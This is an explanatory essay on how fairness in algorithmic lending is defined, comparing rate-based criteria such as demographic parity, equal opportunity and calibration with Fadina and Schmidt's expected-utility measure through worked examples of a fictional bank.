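# Defining fairness in algorithmic lending by expected utility: lender losses and borrower disadvantage

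## How a lender decides, and how fairness is usually measured

In algorithmic lending, a statistical model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, and the lender uses that estimate to approve or refuse credit. The decisions can affect men and women, or different ethnic groups, unequally even when the lender never looks at sex or ethnicity. Researchers have proposed more than twenty ways to measure this inequality. The familiar measures compare rates, such as the share of each group that the lender approves or the share of each group's good borrowers that it refuses. A smaller body of work compares how much better or worse off the decisions leave the people in each group.

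The law also bears on the choice of measure, and in the United States it is changing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. Some claims under it rest on *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice looks neutral but harms one group more than another. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) designed the statistical tests in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* to fit such claims. Federal agencies have since stopped bringing them. The Federal Trade Commission stopped in August 2026, in line with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and others, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued the Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in the rule that implements the Act. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in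 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The European Union's AI regulation, by contrast, classes credit scoring as a high-risk use.

### From an application to a decision

A bank starts with facts about the applicant (income, debts, time in the current job, payment history) and about the loan, such as its size. From these it estimates the probability of repayment, using a model fitted to its past loans. The model is often a logistic regression and increasingly a machine-learning model. Familiar consumer credit scores, on scales such as 300 to 850, express much the same information in other units. The bank then picks a cutoff, such as 70%, and lends only to applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is at least that high.

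The cutoff is a business decision that may reflect the lender's appetite for risk, the product, market conditions or the demands of supervisors. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that most fairness measures change whenever the cutoff does. Hurlin and colleagues assume that banks leave the protected attribute out of the model to comply with regulation. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) warned in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other facts in the file can still stand in for it.

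Every application ends in one of four ways. The table below shows the outcomes for 200 fictional applicants, half from a *protected group*, which may be at a disadvantage, and half from the *comparison group*. To keep the arithmetic easy, the model gives only two scores, 90% and 40%, and the bank's cutoff is 70% for everyone.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (score 90%) and repays | 72 | 36 |
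| Approved (score 90%) and defaults | 8 | 4 |
| Refused (score 40%), would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Refused (score 40%), would have defaulted | 12 | 36 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A real bank could not fill in the two rows for refused applicants, because it learns whether people repay only by lending to them. LendingClub, a US online lender, issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications in the 2012 cohort that *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyzes. The records show 8,644 defaults among the loans but contain no repayment data for the rejected applications, which make up 86% of the total.

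Lenders occasionally risk losses by lending to applicants they would otherwise refuse, to find out how many would repay. Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these borrowers with Monedo's ordinary customers. Among the ordinary customers, 39% defaulted, meaning they fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of the random sample. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so a rough calculation suggests that between one in six and a little over one in four of the people it refused would have repaid. These are the most important people to count in a fairness audit, and nearly every other lender has to guess how many there are.

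### The standard criteria

A group's *base rate* is the share of its applicants who would repay if they got the loan. In the table it is 80% for the comparison group (72 plus 8 out of 100) and 60% for the protected group.

*Demographic parity* means equal approval rates. The bank approves 80% of the comparison group and 40% of the protected group, so it fails.

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced with loans as an example, requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay. The bank fails this test because it approves 72 of 80 such people (90%) in the comparison group and 36 of 60 (60%) in the protected group. *Equalized odds* also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. The bank fails this condition too, approving 8 of 20 (40%) in the comparison group and 4 of 40 (10%) in the protected group.

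*Calibration* requires that people with the same predicted risk default at the same rate, whatever their group. The bank's scores meet this requirement because, in both groups, nine in ten applicants with a score of 90% repay, and four in ten of those with a score of 40% would.

The credit-scoring literature often uses other names for these criteria. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) use *independence* for demographic parity, *separation* for equalized odds and *sufficiency* for a family of criteria that includes calibration. A closely related criterion, *predictive parity*, requires that the same share of approved borrowers repay in each group. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) lists it among the standard criteria, alongside equal approval rates and equalized odds. The bank in the table also satisfies predictive parity, since 90% of its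 loans are repaid in each group. But in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on predicting reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff. An example appears below.

The hidden outcomes matter more for some fairness criteria than others. Anyone with the bank's decisions can compute approval rates, but equal opportunity depends on how many people would have repaid, including those the bank refused. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that checking equal opportunity on approved applicants alone is useless. Everyone in that set got a loan, so the approval rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero.

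The bank can predict the missing outcomes, but prediction errors then distort the estimated base rate more in the group with more refusals. Suppose the bank estimates that 50% of refused applicants would have repaid, when the true figure is 40%. It overcounts repayers by 2 in the comparison group, which has 20 refusals, and by 6 in the protected group, which has 60. Its estimated base rates are therefore 82% and 66%, a gap of 16 points when the true gap is 20. Valdrighi and colleagues allow that a refused applicant's outcome either exists but is hidden, or is undefined because an outcome exists only if a loan is made. The table assumes that the outcome exists.

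### Why the criteria conflict

The bank's scores are accurate for both groups and it applies the same cutoff to everyone, but its decisions still fail demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

The bank can equalize approval rates by approving 40 more applicants from the protected group. All of them will have scores of 40%, because the bank has already approved everyone with a higher score. Of the 40 new loans, 16 are repaid and 24 default. The approval rates are now both 80%, but the bank approves 70% of the protected group's applicants who would default, compared with 40% of the comparison group's, and only 65% of its loans to the protected group are repaid.

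Equal opportunity requires 45 extra approvals instead of 40. The lender then approves 54 of the protected group's 60 repayers, or 90%. The group's overall approval rate also rises to 85%, above the comparison group's 80%, so demographic parity now fails in the other direction.

Equalized odds is even harder to satisfy. Unless the bank approves everyone or no one, it must give some people with good scores worse treatment. One solution uses lotteries, which Hardt and colleagues allow. The bank approves about 62 of the 80 comparison applicants who score 90%, every protected applicant who scores 90%, and about 14 of the 60 protected applicants who score 40%. It then approves roughly 69% of repayers and 31% of defaulters in each group. As a result, about 18 people with a 90% chance of repaying are denied loans, while about 14 people with a 40% chance receive them.

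Cleverer design would not remove the difficulty, because an identity ties the rates together. Chouldechova states it for reoffending, and it carries over to loans. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $v$ the share of its approved applicants who repay, $T$ the share of its repayers whom the lender approves, and $F$ the share of its defaulters whom the lender approves. Then

$$F = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot T$$

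The formula follows from the definitions of these rates. For every approved repayer there are $(1-v)/v$ approved defaulters, and the factor $b/(1-b)$ converts a share of the repayers into a share of the defaulters. For the comparison group the formula gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4, and for the protected group 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.1, as in the table. If $v$ is equal across the groups, as predictive parity requires, and $T$ is equal, as equal opportunity requires, then $F$ must differ whenever $b$ does, unless every loan is repaid or the lender approves no one. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can therefore coexist, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) observes, but only if the lender approves defaulters at different rates in the two groups.

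Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about scores before any cutoff is applied. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, future repayers have the same average score in each group, and future defaulters do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if one of those cases approximately holds. In the table, repayers average a score of 85% in the comparison group and 70% in the protected group, while defaulters average 60% and 45%.

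Even with perfect prediction, one conflict would remain, between equalized odds and demographic parity. A bank that knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to them, would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, because it would approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Hardt and colleagues see this as a flaw in demographic parity, since such a predictor can hardly be discriminatory.

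### What equal rates leave out

None of these criteria includes a term for how a decision affects the applicant. *Expected utility* adds one by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and summing the results.

Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, repaying a loan leaves a borrower 10 points better off than being refused, while defaulting leaves the borrower 20 points worse off. For a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying, the loan has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. For a borrower with a 40% chance, it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so that borrower is better off being refused. The borrower's break-even probability lies between these two, and the lender has its own, which may differ.

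If the bank drops its cutoff to 30%, it approves all 200 applicants. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold, because the bank approves everyone in both groups. The scores are as well calibrated as before. Predictive parity fails, because the comparison group repays 80% of its loans and the protected group repays 60%. On the invented point values, the comparison group gains an average of 4 points per applicant and the protected group loses an average of 2. Under the old cutoff, which failed most of the criteria, the groups gained averages of 5.6 and 2.8 points. Equalizing approval rates this way therefore made both groups worse off and widened the gap between them.

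That result depends heavily on how many points a borrower is assumed to lose by defaulting. If the borrower loses 5 points instead of 20, approving everyone raises the averages from 6.8 to 7 and from 3.4 to 4, so the lower cutoff benefits both groups. The protected group still has the lower average, but the gap is smaller than before.

Under some assumptions, equalizing rates also equalizes expected utility. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) derives the standard criteria as special cases of equal expected utility. Demographic parity, for instance, is the right criterion if an approval is worth the same to a borrower who repays as to one who defaults. That assumption is hard to believe for loans. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann stress that a person wrongly refused misses a chance to get ahead, while a person who defaults ends up in debt and finds later credit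 harder to get. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) builds the same asymmetry into a model of credit scores, in which repayment raises the score, default lowers it and refusal does not change it.

Two groups can thus have equal rates and still end up unequally well off under the same policy. There are four main views on whether this makes the lender unfair. Defenders of equal rates hold that a lender owes each group the same chance of approval, or the same chance for people who would repay. Under a utility-based definition, a policy is unfair when it leaves the protected group with lower expected utility than the comparison group. Fadina and Schmidt (2024) develop this definition in *When fairness metrics fail*, for mortgages among other cases. On a third view, the lender is fair if it treats equal risks equally, with one cutoff for all, whatever gaps between groups result. Others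 would replace the goal of equality with that of raising welfare, for example by making the worst-off group as well off as possible. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) applies this rule to men and women who would repay their loans.

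## The case for equal approval and error rates

Judging lenders by approval and error rates requires less prior agreement than any of the other views. A regulator needs only the lender's decisions, each applicant's group and, for error rates, the repayment records. The regulator does not need to see the lender's code, which may be secret, and nobody has to decide how bad a default is for the borrower. Hardt and colleagues call such measures *oblivious* because they depend only on the prediction, the outcome and the group.

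Rates also give the lender less discretion over the result. A lender that had to show it left two groups equally well off could choose utilities that made them appear so. In the example bank, cutting the borrower's loss from a default from 20 points to 5 was enough to turn lending to everyone from harmful to beneficial. The approval rate doesn't depend on these utilities, since the bank approved 40 of the protected group's 100 applicants whatever values it assigns. The argument is weaker for error rates, because the lender has some discretion in estimating how many refused applicants would have repaid.

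### Equal chances for people who would repay

The moral argument for equal opportunity depends on what could justify refusing someone a loan. If the only good reason is that the person would not repay, then two people who would both repay have the same claim to credit, and it is hard to defend giving one a 90% chance of approval and the other 60%. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend the general principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm.

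Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender, rather than the applicants, should bear the burden of not knowing in advance who would repay. With one cutoff for everyone, the example bank refuses 24 people in the protected group who would repay, because its model cannot tell them apart from the 36 who would default. Under equal opportunity, the bank makes 45 extra loans, of which 27 end in default. The bank takes those losses, and unlike the applicants, it can improve the model. If a better model identified the repayers perfectly, the bank could reach the same approval rate among repayers with 18 new loans and no new defaults.

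Hardt and colleagues estimated what this would cost lenders, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They counted a default if someone fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. This definition is broad, so at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, people had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a new loan. They assumed that a lender would break even at that 18% risk.

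A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% as much profit as the most profitable policy, which sets a separate cutoff for each racial group. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single cutoff, black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than others did, while under demographic parity they found it easier. Equalized odds earned less than equal opportunity because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. Because default was defined broadly, the ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages.

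Hardt and colleagues also proved that an audit of rates cannot always detect ethnic profiling. They constructed a case in which scores, repayments and group membership follow exactly the same pattern at two lenders. The first lender has a sound measure of financial conduct but adjusts it by the language applicants speak at home, which stands in for ethnicity. The second uses only income, which differs between ethnic groups. No audit of rates could distinguish the two lenders, although only the first profiles people by ethnicity. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating unequal rates as a reason for closer scrutiny, and neither equal nor unequal rates as proof.

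### Testing a credit model

Even a fair lender's approval and error rates will differ a little between groups by chance. Hurlin and colleagues designed a test of whether a gap is too large to be due to chance. For approval rates, they compare the numbers of men and women a model approves and refuses with the numbers expected if approval were unrelated to gender. If a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, they reject the hypothesis that the model is fair. For equal opportunity, they run the same test on only borrowers who repaid.

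The study used 1,000 German consumer loans, 690 to men and 310 to women. About 28% of the men and 35% of the women defaulted. The study fitted six kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, and tested each against six fairness criteria. Two criteria concerned approval rates, overall and among similar applicants, three concerned error rates, and one was a form of calibration.

When the models used gender as an input, 18 of the 36 tests rejected fairness, including all 12 tests of approval rates. Without gender, only two did, both for the neural network's approval rates. But leaving gender out was not always enough. Hurlin and colleagues built a second decision tree from the same data, also without gender, changing only the range of technical settings searched. The first tree had passed all six tests, but the second failed four.

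When the second tree treated every applicant as having no telephone, the gap in approval rates was no longer statistically significant. The probability that the model ranked a random repayer above a random defaulter fell only slightly, from 83.9% to 83.3%.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of fairness in a sample this small. With 310 women and 690 men, a rough calculation suggests the tests could miss a gap of about six percentage points in approval rates. That helps explain how several models passed every test at once, even though the criteria conflict when base rates differ. The records also cover only loans a bank had already made, and the models were tested on the same loans they were trained on.

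Hurlin and colleagues avoided that last problem by using a larger set of Taiwanese credit card records, with 8,575 clients set aside for testing. Most models passed again. Two failed on approval rates, and one of those also failed on equal opportunity. In this test, a gap of about two percentage points in approval rates would usually have been enough for a model to fail.

### Do unequal error rates wrong anyone?

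Philosophers and lawyers have argued about error rates mainly because of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the company's reply concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. How to treat someone depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Hellman describes a doctor who thought a bat in the house was unlikely to have bitten a baby but recommended rabies shots anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal.

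Hellman proposes comparing groups by the ratio of a lender's two error rates, the rate of approving people who default and the rate of refusing people who would repay. At the example bank, this ratio is 4 to 1 for the comparison group and 1 to 4 for the protected group. The bank appears to give the comparison group the benefit of the doubt and deny it to the protected group.

Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead. The bank has one cutoff for everyone, and the ratios differ because more of the protected group has low scores. But Hellman still sees two reasons to investigate. The data may be biased, as arrest records are when police watch one group more closely. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If inferior schools led many black people to leave school early, a tool that counts this against them makes past mistreatment a reason to treat them worse now.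 Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*.

In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Robert Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. A general problem with error rates is that they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose 100 more people with scores of 40% apply from the protected group, and the bank refuses them all. Forty of them would have repaid. The share of the group's repayers that the bank approves falls from 60% to 36%, although the bank treats each score exactly as before. A lender could also raise the group's rates without making any more loans, by discouraging weaker applicants in the protected group from applying.

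Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a fuller counterexample. Each person receives a coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. A label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. If the coins land in line with their labels, the results are:

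| Outcome | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, lands heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands tails | 7 | 6 |
| All people | 20 | 20 |

In lending terms, heads is repayment and a prediction of heads is an approval. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, so unequal base rates cannot explain the differences between them. The approval rate is 60% in room A and 50% in room B. The algorithm approves 90% of repayers in room A but only 60% in room B, and it approves 30% of defaulters in room A and 40% in room B. Of the people it approves, 75% repay in room A and 60% in room B. Hellman's ratio is 3 to 1 in room A and 1 to 1 in room B. Hedden checks eleven criteria, and the algorithm satisfies only calibration.

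Yet the algorithm never uses the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there all have close to a 50% chance of landing heads. Hedden concludes that none of the ten failed criteria is necessary for fairness.

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a lender estimates a person's chance of repaying from the records of other people. Hedden grants that the example is unrealistic, since race and gender affect people's circumstances but rooms do not affect coins. One case is still enough to show that a criterion is not necessary everywhere, though it does not settle what fairness requires of lenders. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*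 (2022) argues that a criterion can be a requirement in one setting and not in another, so arguments from single examples do not generalize.

The example also depends on a very unlikely division of the coins. If someone dealt these 40 coins at random, room A would have about a 1 in 138 billion chance of getting exactly this set of 20. When rates differ this much between thousands of men and women, chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap must come from some link between gender and risk, or between gender and the model's accuracy, and a regulator has good reason to look for that link. Hedden accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness, so the practical disagreement with Hellman is smaller than it first appears.

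Hedden's argument is also mainly about predictions. A fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and one remedy Hedden mentions is to set different risk cutoffs for different groups, which is how a lender would normally achieve equal opportunity. Someone could therefore accept everything the coin example shows and still favour a rule that requires equal opportunity.

### Approvals that end in default

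Even if equal rates are a proper goal, another objection is that a loan that ends in default raises the approval rate as much as one that is repaid. Equal opportunity excludes applicants who would default. Hurlin and colleagues warn that equalizing approval rates could lead to more defaults in the protected group, and that these would probably harm borrowers far more than being refused.

*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how decisions change people's welfare. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) shows that statistical fairness criteria have no general theoretical connection to welfare-based criteria, though some of them coincide under particular conditions.

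At the example bank, equal opportunity requires 45 extra loans to the protected group. If a borrower loses 20 points by defaulting, these loans lower the group's average from 2.8 points per applicant to −0.8. If a borrower loses only 5 points, they raise it from 3.4 to 3.85. In both cases, the bank approves 90% of repayers in each group, so an auditor who looked only at that rate could not tell whether the extra loans had helped or harmed the protected group.

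## Equal expected utility for borrowers in each group

Whether the extra loans helped or harmed the protected group depends on what each outcome is worth to the borrower. Fadina and Schmidt propose a definition of fairness that uses these values to compare what the groups gain on average.

### The utility difference

Fadina and Schmidt give a utility to each of the four outcomes of a lending decision. A group's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by the share of the group with each outcome. For the example bank, with the same point values as before, the figures are:

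| Outcome | Symbol for its utility | Points | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repays | $U_R$ | 10 | 72% | 36% |
| Approved and defaults | $U_D$ | −20 | 8% | 4% |
| Refused, would have repaid | $U_M$ | 0 | 8% | 24% |
| Refused, would have defaulted | $U_S$ | 0 | 12% | 36% |
| Expected utility | | | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The *utility difference* is the comparison group's expected utility, $E_0[U]$, minus the protected group's, $E_1[U]$:

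$$UD = E_0[U] - E_1[U]$$

The bank's utility difference is 5.6 − 2.8 = 2.8 points. A positive difference is a disadvantage for the protected group. A negative difference means the protected group does better. Fadina and Schmidt do not count that as unfair, though they mention that one could use the absolute value instead. Most rate criteria, by contrast, are violated no matter which group has the higher rate.

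Since a small gap may be acceptable, the definition includes a tolerance, $\tau$. A policy puts the protected group at a disadvantage at level $\tau$ if $UD > \tau$. The bank passes with a tolerance of 3 points but fails with a tolerance of 0, the level Fadina and Schmidt call fairness. A positive tolerance is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities. Multiplying every utility by ten would raise the bank's utility difference from 2.8 to 28, and the equivalent tolerance would be 30.

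The utility difference splits into three parts, each a gap in utility times a gap in probability. Write $p_R$, $p_D$, $p_M$ and $p_S$ for the shares of a group with each outcome, and $a$ for its approval rate. Then

$$E[U] = p_R U_R + p_D U_D + p_M U_M + p_S U_S$$

Everyone whom the lender approves either repays or defaults, so $p_D = a - p_R$. Everyone else would either have repaid or have defaulted, so $p_M = 1 - a - p_S$. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

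$$E[U] = p_R(U_R - U_D) + p_S(U_S - U_M) + a(U_D - U_M) + U_M$$

The last term is the same for both groups and disappears when one subtracts one group's expected utility from the other's. With $\Delta$ for the comparison group's share minus the protected group's,

$$UD = (U_R - U_D)\,\Delta p_R + (U_S - U_M)\,\Delta p_S + (U_D - U_M)\,\Delta a$$

For the bank, this is 30 × 0.36 + 0 × (−0.24) + (−20) × 0.4 = 10.8 + 0 − 8 = 2.8. The comparison group gains 10.8 points because more of its loans end well. It loses 8 because it has more loans overall, and the formula first counts every loan as a default.

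Fadina and Schmidt use the same utilities for everyone as benchmarks for comparing groups, without assuming that a default affects every borrower equally. If the utilities differed between groups, for instance because one group had more savings, some of their results would need reformulating.

Fadina and Schmidt also set up the definition for people with similar characteristics, such as the same credit rating. Taken literally, this would reverse the verdict on the example bank. Applicants with a score of 90% gain 7 points on average in both groups, and the bank refuses applicants with a score of 40%, who gain nothing in either group. The utility difference is therefore zero at each score. The whole 2.8-point gap arises because 80% of the comparison group has the high score but only 40% of the protected group does. Anyone who thinks this gap matters must therefore hold the lender responsible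 for the average across the whole group, including the part that comes from unequal credit risk. The whole-group reading fits Fadina and Schmidt's use of the definition better, because their own examples compare groups that differ in how often they succeed.

### When equal rates guarantee equal utility

If each of the four outcomes is as common in one group as in the other, every gap in the formula is zero, and so is the difference in expected utility, whatever the utilities are. Fadina and Schmidt prove this and note that checking three outcomes is enough, because each group's shares add up to 100%. No other condition guarantees equality for every set of utilities, because if any share differed, some utilities would give the protected group a lower expected utility.

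This guarantee is of little use to most lenders. The shares of repayers with and without a loan add up to a group's base rate, so groups can have equal outcomes only if their base rates are equal. The example bank's groups have base rates of 80% and 60%, so they don't meet this condition.

Equalizing a single rate guarantees much less. The bank already satisfies predictive parity, with a utility difference of 2.8. The other common criteria give these results:

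| Policy | Comparison group | Protected group | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 70% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Demographic parity, with 40 extra loans | 5.6 | −0.4 | 6.0 |
| Equal opportunity, with 45 extra loans | 5.6 | −0.8 | 6.4 |
| Equalized odds, by lottery | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Loans for everyone | 4.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |

Only equalized odds narrows the gap, and it does this by making both groups worse off. The rate criteria do better if a borrower loses 5 points for a default instead of 20. The utility difference is then 3.4 under the single cutoff, 3.0 under demographic parity and 2.95 under equal opportunity.

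In some cases no approval rate could close the gap. Fadina and Schmidt imagine a college that admits 80% of each group. Of the students it admits, 90% of the comparison group and 70% of the protected group graduate. If a degree is worth $170,000 and every other outcome is worth nothing, the utility difference is 170,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = $27,200 per applicant. Admitting everyone from the protected group would still leave a gap of $3,400. If students who drop out also carry $60,000 of debt, the gap under equal admission rates grows to $36,800. To close the gap, the college would have to help more of the protected group's students graduate. For mortgages, Fadina and Schmidt recommend both adjusting approval rates and making default less damaging.

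Fadina and Schmidt prove that there is no disadvantage if three conditions hold together: base rates are equal, equalized odds holds, and a default is worth as much to a borrower as a refusal is to someone who would have repaid. The last condition is implausible for loans, but it is also unnecessary. Equalized odds means that the lender approves the same share of repayers in each group, and likewise the same share of defaulters. If base rates are also equal, each of the four outcomes is equally common in both groups, so by the first guarantee there is no disadvantage, whatever the utilities.

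Fadina and Schmidt also note that demographic parity and equalized odds together do not guarantee equal expected utility. They are right, but the guarantee fails only in a narrow case. As before, let $b$ be a group's base rate, and $T$ and $F$ the shares of its repayers and its defaulters whom the lender approves. The group's approval rate is $F + b(T - F)$. If $T$, $F$ and the approval rate are each equal across groups but $b$ is not, then $T$ must equal $F$. The lender then approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as it would if it approved everyone or approved applicants at random. A lender whose credit scores have any effect on its decisions can satisfy both criteria only if base rates are equal, and in that case the utility difference is zero.

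Another of their results applies to lenders like the example bank, where approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group (90%) and refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate in each group (60%). If approval rates were equal too, neither group would be at a disadvantage. At the bank, approval rates differ by 40 percentage points, and approval gives an applicant an average of 7 points more utility than refusal. The difference in approval rates therefore accounts for the whole utility gap of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points.

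A regulator could check a simpler version of this condition if a refusal is worth the same to every applicant. The calculation then doesn't require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The condition is met if each group has the same approval rate and the same share of approved borrowers who repay. Both figures are in the lender's records, and the condition can hold even if overall repayment rates differ between groups.

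Meeting the condition can do harm, though. Every protected-group applicant the bank now refuses scores 40% and would lose an average of 8 points from a loan. The group's average therefore cannot rise above 2.8 unless the bank improves its model or its loans. The bank could reach a utility difference of zero by approving only 40 of the 80 comparison applicants who score 90%. Both groups would then average 2.8 points. The comparison group would lose half its gain and the protected group would gain nothing, which is *levelling down*.

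### How unfair can near-equality be?

Real groups never have exactly equal rates, so auditors often accept gaps smaller than some $\varepsilon$, which is called *ε-fairness*. Fadina and Schmidt's main result is that a process can satisfy ε-fairness and still be "maximally unfair" in utility. They prove that if the shares of loans repaid, or of people rightly refused, differ at all between the groups, the utility difference can be made arbitrarily large by choosing suitable utilities.

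The proof relies on choosing the utilities after the gap is known. Suppose 72.0% of the comparison group and 71.9% of the protected group get loans and repay them. If a repaid loan is worth 1,000,000 points and every other outcome is worth zero, the groups' expected utilities differ by 1,000 points. If the gap were a thousand times smaller, a repaid loan would have to be worth a thousand times more to produce the same difference. Restating dollars in cents similarly makes any difference a hundred times larger without affecting anyone.

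With limits on the utilities the result disappears. Let $K$ be the largest of the three utility gaps in the formula, ignoring signs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest of the three probability gaps. Each term is then at most $\varepsilon K$, so

$$UD \le 3\varepsilon K$$

as Fadina and Schmidt also prove. In the example $K$ is 30, the distance between repaying and defaulting. If every probability gap were one percentage point, the utility difference could not exceed 0.9 points. Because a refusal is worth the same to everyone in the example, the middle term is zero and the limit falls to 0.6.

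"Maximally unfair" is therefore too strong. It naturally suggests that one group gets the best outcome and the other the worst, which cannot happen when the two groups have nearly equal probabilities of each of the four outcomes. The theorem shows that nobody can choose a safe $\varepsilon$ without first deciding how much the outcomes matter. The large gaps in the paper's examples arise where the groups are not nearly equal in every outcome. In the college example, admission rates are equal, but 72% of the comparison group's applicants and 56% of the protected group's earn degrees, a gap of 16 points. The example is good evidence against relying on one equal rate, but it does not show that small gaps in every outcome are dangerous.

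The bound is more useful for reassurance than for measurement. For the example bank's actual approval gap of 40 points, it allows a utility difference of up to 36, but the true difference is 2.8. Fadina and Schmidt derive a tighter bound for lenders whose decisions are equally accurate in both groups, but it still allows a difference of 33.6. Anyone who knows the utilities well enough to state $K$ can usually calculate the utility difference directly.

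### Equal rates as special cases of equal utility

The formula also shows which assumptions turn equal expected utility into each of the familiar criteria. Suppose every loan is worth 1 point, whether or not the borrower repays it, and every refusal is worth 0. The first two terms of the formula are then zero, and the utility difference is the gap in approval rates, 0.4 for the example bank. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* proves more generally that if all loans are worth the same and all refusals are worth the same, the gap in utility is the gap in approval rates multiplied by the difference between the two values.

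Expressing equal opportunity in terms of expected utility takes one more step. If only repaid loans have value, at 1 point each, the average is 0.72 points per applicant in the comparison group and 0.36 in the protected group. These figures are lower than the 90% and 60% that equal opportunity compares, because they are shares of all applicants instead of shares of repayers. They can be converted by dividing the value of a repaid loan by the group's base rate, the share of its applicants who repay. A repaid loan then counts for 1/0.8 = 1.25 points in the comparison group and 1/0.6 = 1.67 in the protected group, and the averages become 0.9 and 0.6. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025) uses the same method to derive equalized odds.

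Taken as a statement about borrowers' welfare, this rescaling would be strange. It makes the same loan worth a third more to a member of the protected group, for no reason except that fewer people in that group would repay. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* reaches equal opportunity in a more natural way, by leaving the utilities alone and restricting whose utility counts. Its term for the feature that separates people with different moral claims is a *claim differentiator*. The main criteria then differ as follows:

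| Criterion | Whose average utility must be equal | What the utilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All applicants | All loans are worth the same, and all refusals are worth the same |
| Equal opportunity | Applicants who would repay | A loan and a refusal differ in value |
| Equalized odds | Repayers, and separately defaulters | A loan and a refusal differ in value for each |
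| Predictive parity | Approved applicants | Repaying and defaulting differ in value |

In every row, the utilities must also be the same for both groups. Most of the criteria require little else. For example, equal opportunity is equivalent to equal utility among repayers whether a loan is worth 1 point to them or 1,000, so anyone who is sure that only repayers have a claim on the lender doesn't need to estimate the loan's value.

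The same work lists what a lender assumes when it adopts equal opportunity for men and women. Everyone the criterion counts must benefit equally from a loan, the consequences for people who default must not matter, and equality must be worth having even if it leaves both men and women worse off. The second assumption is the hardest to accept for lending. Under the example bank's equal-opportunity policy, 39 people default, 27 of them on the extra loans. The policy harms them most, but the criterion gives them no weight.

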